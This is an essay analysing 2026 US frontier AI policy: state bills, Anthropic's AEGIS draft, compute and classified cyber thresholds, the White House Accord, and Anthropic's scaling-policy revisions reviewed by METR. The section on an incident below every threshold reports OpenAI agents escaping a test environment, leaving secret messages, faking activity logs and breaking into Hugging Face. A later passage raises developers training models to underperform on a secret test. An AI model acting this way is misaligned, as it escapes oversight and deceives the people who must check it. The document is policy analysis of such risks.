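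Illinois followed with SB 315, which restores the outside audits that California had dropped. It passed the state's House unanimously, despite opposition from a network backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes the bill as a light burden that falls only on the very largest developers, and takes the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be difficult. The vote suggests that industry doesn't always win, although industry was on both sides of this bill.

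By mid-2026, the American harm figures had become almost standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that every current American bill defined catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. European law covers broader harms, such as violations of rights and damage to the environment.

### An incident below every threshold

The harm figures faced their first serious test in the summer of 2026. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left secret messages for one another, faked parts of their activity logs and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho.

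The law's definitions help to explain why. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk, which is defined using the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. An event that gives early warning of a catastrophe may therefore go unreported because it wasn't close enough to being catastrophic itself.

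Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had several triggers for reporting. He may be right, but SB 1047 also tied its reportable incidents to the risk of critical harm, so officials would have faced a similar judgement. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, and after the hack they called for a stronger SB 53.

Newsom responded in September 2026 with an order that, among other things, asked experts how to bring such incidents within the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). In November the experts recommended wider reporting, with a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. They also wanted developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*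 (2026). That figure would measure what a company does with its models after training, which a threshold on training compute can't do.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Institute for Law & AI says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, which would let federal law override state AI laws. Two other proposals go further in some respects. Transformer reported in December 2026 that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

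The companies were making proposals too. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework that month, with its 10^25 threshold and several options for stopping dangerous models. Under one option, an agency could act if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the developer had skipped a required evaluation or hired an unqualified evaluator.

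From late September 2026, Anthropic privately circulated a draft law, the AEGIS Act, to a small number of congressional offices. Politico obtained it and reported on it on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describe how the government could have stopped a model under this draft:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.
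2. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it to the department.
3. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. It could not do so itself, and no other federal agency could suspend a model at all.
4. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

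The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Critics focused on the fourth step. Mother Jones pointed out that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that enabled large-scale fraud. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents the leading companies had recently disclosed had caused damage on that scale. Mowshowitz thought the complaints had always been valid and that the Hugging Face attack now proved them. He was disappointed that Anthropic had kept such high figures when the case for regulation and the political support for it had grown so much stronger.

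Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied publicly in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced and criticised. Cimino said that the figures came directly from California law and would not limit companies' liability or the government's other tools. The numbers do come from California's SB 53, but legislators negotiated them for a disclosure law, where they determine which risks a company must write about. In the AEGIS draft, they limited the government's emergency power to ask a court to stop a model. The draft also required the danger to be "imminent", while California requires only a "material" risk.

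One argument for a high threshold here is that shutting down a model that millions of people use is drastic, and Heim and Koessler argue that stricter measures should have higher thresholds. Cimino also wanted to guard against abuse of the shutdown power. Anthropic had reason to worry about that, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Mowshowitz took the risk of abuse seriously but argued that when the harm can't be undone, the government has to stop the model first and let the company challenge the decision afterwards. His argument is stronger for a model that could copy itself out of reach than for one that might help with an ordinary cyberattack, where a judge could act in time.

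Mowshowitz went too far when he wrote that a case like Hugging Face would not trigger anything without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Cimino, the draft required developers to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. It also let a court halt a dangerous model that a company was using only internally, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

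Anthropic offered to rewrite the section on preemption to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. It was also working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Cimino said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the harm threshold but suggested no new figure. He acknowledged that the burden of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, but did not offer to let the Commerce Department act before going to court. Amodei later set out five elements as a minimum for any federal law and opposed broad preemption, as Mowshowitz describes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

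If the draft had stayed private, the offices that received it might have adopted the California figures without anyone asking whether they suited an emergency power. Anthropic offered to change the draft after the leak. The company might have made the same changes anyway, since it described the text as a basis for discussion.

### What a 10^26 threshold misses

Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high. Legislators who relied on such estimates would have believed that a 10^26 threshold covered more frontier models than it did.

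Like Anthropic, OpenAI has used less compute than outsiders expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 took less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's researchers expected larger runs to return once companies had enough chips, so some later models may be well above 10^26 operations.

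When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Companies now use much more compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but a developer can still build a leading model with fewer.

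The disclosure probably doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer under the law by training, or starting to train, a single model above 10^26 operations, and the word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model was above that threshold. But the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to Claude models below the threshold. A company that kept every model below it would have no duties under the law, even if it earned billions.

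Anthropic's own framework would close this gap by lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 and adding a test of spending. The effect is easiest to see with five imaginary developers, assuming 2024 prices for compute:

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion in AI revenue, largest model 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Full duties | Covered |
| $5 billion in AI revenue, largest model 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
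| No revenue, $2 billion a year on AI research, largest model 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Lighter duties | Covered |
| $200 million in revenue, $300 million a year on AI research, largest model 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Small company, largest model 4 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The second developer, a rich company with efficient training methods, gains most from a 10^26 threshold and would lose most from Anthropic's proposal. The third, a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet, benefits from California's reliance on revenue. The fourth would do best under Anthropic's framework, which would exempt it completely despite its large model. None of the rules would cover the fifth, whose model took about as much compute to train as DeepSeek-R1.

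Under Anthropic's proposal, the money thresholds would mostly determine which companies are covered. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, so a company that spends $1 billion a year on research could pay for more than 140 of them. Without the money thresholds, the rules would soon cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. It also considers a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, which would cover a much steadier number of models each year.

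The 10^25 proposal would bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation, which is evidence against a purely self-interested motive. But the company would also benefit, because the same rules would bind its most efficient large competitors and it can easily afford the evaluations. Whatever the motive, Anthropic knew in June 2026 how much compute its models had used, and the legislators considering its proposal did not. Six months later, it published the figure that best supported a lower threshold.

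Even a threshold ten times lower would soon be out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixteenfold a year, then in ten months developers will be able to do with 10^25 operations what now takes 10^26. Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may eventually have to replace the compute threshold, and that until then an agency should review the criteria at least once a year. If compute needs fall that fast, a yearly review could come two months too late.

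## Who sets the US capability threshold when the test is classified?

The thresholds in California's law and in the bills before Congress are public, so anyone can argue about them, but very few people may see the federal government's capability threshold. President Trump called for it in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. It relies on a test of what a model can do in cybersecurity, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, rather than on training compute, which Biden's earlier order used. The order came after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April, a model that the company says has found thousands of software flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

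### Who does what under the order

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) divides the work among several agencies. The most important is the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department.

| Step | Who acts | Whom they consult | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain a benchmark of cyber capability | The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and NIST | Nothing, because the benchmark is classified |
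| Decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Defense Department | Nothing, because the threshold is classified |
| Design a framework for reviewing models | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with AI developers | The same officials as for the benchmark | Only leaks, although the framework is not classified |
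| Submit a model for review | The developer, if it wants to | Nobody | Whatever the developer or the government announces |
| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | The developer and the government | Nobody | No criteria |

The wording on the NSA's role is ambiguous. The three agencies are to "determine the threshold", but "such a determination" is then left to the NSA's director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director rules on each model. On either reading, the director makes the final decision and the others advise.

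The order names the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build the benchmark, but published summaries disagree about who does so. The think tank IAPS lists the same three agencies, while the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a group led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) omits the Treasury. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* counts NIST among the builders, but the other agencies only have to consult it. This mistake matters because NIST usually publishes its drafts and lets anyone comment.

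A designation creates no legal duty. The developer can choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from that release, although many reports count them back from the public release. If the partners had the model for a month before the public release, officials could have it two months before the public.

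### From 90 days to 30

In early May the White House was considering a much stronger order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the government might get a formal role in vetting every new model before it reached the market. A group of officials and technology executives would have designed the process. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office was also discussing Pentagon-led tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory. By 20 May the plan was voluntary, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which cites The Information.

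It isn't clear who brought about that change. The Times reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, which is close to what Trump signed. Companies had opportunities to object when White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI around the end of April, and when the cyber director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, on 19 May. But none of these reports describes a company asking for a voluntary scheme.

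The evidence about the length of the review is slightly better. New Kerala's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026) cites a CNN report of 21 May that one draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted about 14. The final figure was 30 days, so they got 60 of the roughly 76 days they wanted cut. CNN relied on anonymous sources, though, and the account doesn't identify the companies. The 90-day and 30-day figures may also measure different periods, because reports on the draft refer only to "release", not to release to trusted partners.

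Trump had planned to sign the 90-day version on 21 May. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that he postponed it, saying he did not want to impede America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser, reportedly warned him against the voluntary review. Twelve days later Trump signed the order with the shorter period. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called it "an important step forward", according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*.

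### The June suspension

On 12 June the government used export controls, not the new order, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and the Commerce Department told the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026) and DW. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, reportedly because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

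The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, citing a new evaluation of their "diversion risks", the risks that a technology reaches people who are not supposed to have it. He gave no test score or other value that the models had to meet. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

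Section 3 of Trump's order does not authorise mandatory licensing, but it doesn't stop the Commerce Department from requiring a licence under export law. Anthropic lost the use of its most powerful models seven weeks before the government's classified benchmark was due.

This gave companies a strong reason to want written rules. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By early July, officials and companies were discussing voluntary benchmarks, timelines and rules on who could use new models, according to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). Noqta's *White House Nears Voluntary AI Release Framework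 With OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic* (2026), also based on the Financial Times, reports that the deal was meant to replace ad hoc export controls. A company deciding whether to join a "voluntary" review would have had those controls in mind.

### A framework for participants only

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but did not publish it. An official said the White House would not share details with everyone merely because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

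Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the National Cyber Director's office had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that they submitted joint edits. Neither the draft nor the edits seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell what the companies asked for or got. The companies had good reason to want a single process that covered their rivals too. In June and July each had been dealing with the government separately, and a company that gives officials a model for 30 days could lose a month to a competitor that doesn't.

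Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear*, a vendor's blog post relaying a TechTimes article, makes the stronger claim that five companies, including Microsoft and xAI, were helping to design the threshold itself. This would be very important if true, but the post is weak evidence for it. The post wrongly describes the review as mandatory, and the order gives developers a part in designing the framework but not the benchmark.

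On 4 August, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Those present reportedly agreed to it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). But the White House announced no agreements (Campus Technology, 2026, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*), and Forlini found it unclear whether the text was final (2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There seems to be no public list of signatories.

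The framework's known contents come from leaks. Nolan reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Developers should submit models nearly ready to launch. During the review, the company's own employees may have only limited access to the model.

The order itself does not mention closed-source models. Someone added the closed-source condition in a document the public can't read, and it seems to exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nolan found disagreement about whom this helps. Developers of open models avoid a delay, but some fear customers will prefer government-approved closed models. The condition also seems to exclude the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though their developers probably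 wouldn't volunteer for an American review.

### The arguments about secrecy

Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts one reason for classifying the benchmark. If adversaries knew the test, they could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the test and wanted to avoid review might also train its model to do badly on the test's tasks while leaving the underlying skill intact.

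These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but weaker reasons to hide the threshold, how officials chose it, or how many models have crossed it. Examiners keep questions secret before an exam but still publish the pass mark. A published threshold might hint at how serious an attack officials think the country can withstand, but it would reveal little to someone who had never seen the tasks.

Secrecy also removes most outside checks. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Outsiders can't use freedom of information requests to get the criteria or the results, so they can't tell how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it evenly. The order gives companies no way to appeal a designation and creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

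Officials could realistically treat companies unevenly, because they help decide who gets early access to the strongest models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic was challenging in court. Nolan quotes similar objections from people with different aims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

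The earlier system was not fully open either. Gizmodo notes that the Commerce Department's testing center shared information about models' capabilities with the public. But the Congressional Research Service says the agreements giving NIST access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes to keep the benchmark classified and add an independent check. Her main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch mistakes. She makes two proposals:

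- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models. Government agencies would still make the final decision.
- NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

The research centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. A bigger weakness is that these centres depend on government sponsors, often the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical errors but might be reluctant to challenge a threshold that suited their sponsor. The second proposal would do more for outsiders, because a company refused early access could compare itself with published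 criteria.

### A threshold that every new model might cross

A fixed capability threshold also becomes outdated. One based on today's cyber defences would catch more models as they improve, whereas a compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models as developers learn to do more with less compute.

Suppose officials tested models against the same 100 well-defended computer systems and covered any model that could break into at least 20 of them. If successive models broke into 10, 25, 45 and 70, every model after the first would be covered. As the compute needed for the same ability fell, cheaper models from many more developers would be covered too. Events in 2026 were already moving this way. In April the concern was mainly about one Anthropic model, but by late July OpenAI and Google had also worked with the government before releasing new models, as Forlini describes.

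Once every new model is covered, the designation no longer helps officials decide which ones need attention. They would need many more reviewers or have to pass most models after a quick look. A 30-day wait could become routine for every participating developer.

Officials could avoid this by repeating the test against current defences. The order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and if defenders fixed them as fast as models learned to find them, scores would not rise. Officials could also limit reviews to state-of-the-art models, as the leaked definition seems to do. That would keep the number of reviews manageable, but a model as dangerous as one covered last year would not be reviewed once better models existed.

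The order tells the agencies to "maintain" the benchmark but sets no timetable for revising the threshold. The Congressional Research Service raises the concern that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage. Because the threshold is secret, the public can't tell whether it covers too many models or too few.

### The White House Accord

In September the administration asked the companies to develop standards themselves. On the 29th, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump,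 top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The one-page document commits each company to technical controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

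The companies meet regularly under the Accord to develop these standards and best practices, and there is no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The December statement leaves open whether the minimum will be the same for all six. Neither the Accord nor the statement seems to provide for comment by the public or by developers that did not sign, such as Microsoft.

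Outsiders have a way to reach the task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is supposed to work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days began when Trump announced the task force on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February, the day after the companies' standards are due.

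When companies draft the standards, they will have to decide what counts as a failure. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the controls must ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". One company might count any unplanned internet connection as a failure, while another might count only a successful break-in. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so a company could hire its auditor before it has settled on a definition.

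## How do AI companies set their own evaluation thresholds?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all call for large developers to have a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. They mostly let the developer choose the triggers, so a company's own threshold partly serves as a public rule even though no legislator has voted on it.

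Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks. Anthropic's is worth examining closely because METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared one of its thresholds with the company's internal data in 2026. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, when version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic addresses SB 53's legal definitions in separate documents.

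### A threshold written in words

Most of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy are not defined by a test score. One concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and another concerns models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to design new ones. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its staff have to make a case from the available evidence.

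Of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for automated research comes closest to being numerical. A model crosses it if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if there is a "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", plausibly due in large part to automated research.

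Doubling here means making two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold a year:

one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold growth

two normal years in one: 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth

The most prominent measure of this progress is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

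Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed a threshold as part of a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months:

1. The company's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees comment on it. Anthropic usually also asks "trusted external parties", who are the first outsiders to see it.
3. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, make the final decision.
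4. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees who help to oversee Anthropic, receive the report. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.
5. If there is a formal external review, the reviewers get a nearly complete copy within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment.
6. The public gets a version with redactions.

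The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Outsiders have no vote, but the Trust can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers.

### Six revisions

A revision loosens a rule if it allows something the old text forbade. It clarifies the rule if the old text was ambiguous and the new text picks one reading. The difference matters most when a new model is close to the threshold, because even a clarification can then decide whether the model counts as crossing it.

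| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after at most three months of improvements to a model | Six months | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Capabilities don't come in neat levels |
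| May 2025 | Security need not stop the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider a state has compromised | Theft by the few capable employees adds little to the risks at this level |
| February 2026 | Release a model past a threshold only with the required safeguards | Plans for Anthropic, and recommendations for the whole industry that it doesn't promise to follow alone | If one company paused, less careful ones would set the pace |
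| April 2026 | AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Capabilities must improve twice as fast; doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| July 2026 | Unclear whether AI that merely offset a slowdown in progress could count | It doesn't count | Steady progress is a weaker sign of runaway acceleration |

Anthropic responded to missing two of its numerical rules by relaxing one and removing the other in its 2024 policy revision. It disclosed on its policy page that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and the revision extended the deadline. The delay was trivial, and better tests may well be worth a longer wait. Anthropic had also not designed some tests to show the required safety margin, which was meant to hold even if a model grew sixfold in effective compute (compute adjusted for better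 algorithms). The revision dropped the sixfold figure.

Critics were more worried about who would judge the results. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant objected that the chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to release models. Another replied that the old policy hadn't fully specified the tests either, and that the executives only accept or reject a written case that a model is below the threshold. The old tests were less fixed than the critic suggested, but the person accepting the case still runs the company that would sell the model.

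The two 2025 revisions came shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. Opus 4 was the first model to need the company's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, because tests suggested it might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not done so. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the current one contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests, which were still missing.

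Obsolete was right that Anthropic dropped a commitment, but its description of this as done "quietly" is only partly fair. The policy's change log explains the decision, while the summary on Anthropic's website mentions only the commitment's replacement. Anthropic also loosened the policy when it changed the security rule eight days before the release. Its stated reason was that the danger from this kind of model comes mainly from large numbers of users getting around the model's safeguards. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's security would have met the old rule.

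The February 2026 revision went furthest, removing the general rule that Anthropic could not release a model past a threshold without the required safeguards. Two weeks earlier, the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated research, but wrote that confidently ruling out that the model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic's argument about less careful competitors is serious, but the company conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In place of the rule, it added regular risk reports and promised to delay development in some cases, for example if it had a clear lead with a model past the research threshold.

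The April change looks like a real clarification, since the old phrase could be read either way, but Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach. A post quoted in *wunan's Shortform* pointed out that heavy users on the company's staff had already reported a median doubling of their output with AI. On the productivity reading, Anthropic might already have been at the threshold. A reply doubted the figures because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, which is also a good reason not to base a threshold on self-reports.

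The July revision, which took effect on the 8th, settled another ambiguity in the same direction. According to METR, models that Anthropic had on the 15th may already have crossed the threshold.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic about this threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the use of staff surveys and said the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic agreed to changes, which the updated review took into account.

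In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called an overall factor above two "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

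METR then spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, investigating how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and use of AI. They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

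That estimate depends on which models go into it. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's published model reports was about 1.7, and adding the company's newer internal models raised it to 1.9. An outsider who could test only released models would therefore have seen less acceleration. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

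METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a compute threshold would have given no warning of it. The best guess in the study was that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. Employees using the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that is even roughly right, productivity rose twelvefold while progress only doubled, so Anthropic's choice in April between the two readings mattered a great deal.

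Each part of the threshold leaves some room for disagreement:

| What "dramatic acceleration" requires | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Progress at double the expected rate, observed or forecast | An estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval that includes 2 |
| Progress at double the fastest rate over at least three model generations without much help from AI | A comparison with March 2024 to October 2025, when some AI help may already have raised the rate |
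| A plausible case that automated research is a substantial cause | AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration, though other factors played a large part in late 2025 |
| Further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues | A "significant risk" of it, and no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months |

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, commented on her colleagues' report that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thought it plausible that the July models had crossed what it called an early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

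Cotra's reading seems reasonable. The threshold requires only that Anthropic observe or expect a doubling, and that the link to automation be plausible. The strongest argument against her reading is that a "significant risk" of further acceleration is less than the policy's "seems likely". An estimate of 1.9 with such a wide interval doesn't show whether the true figure is above or below 2, so somebody has to decide how to treat the uncertainty. Under the policy, Anthropic makes that decision, because the threshold is met only "if we determine" that it is.

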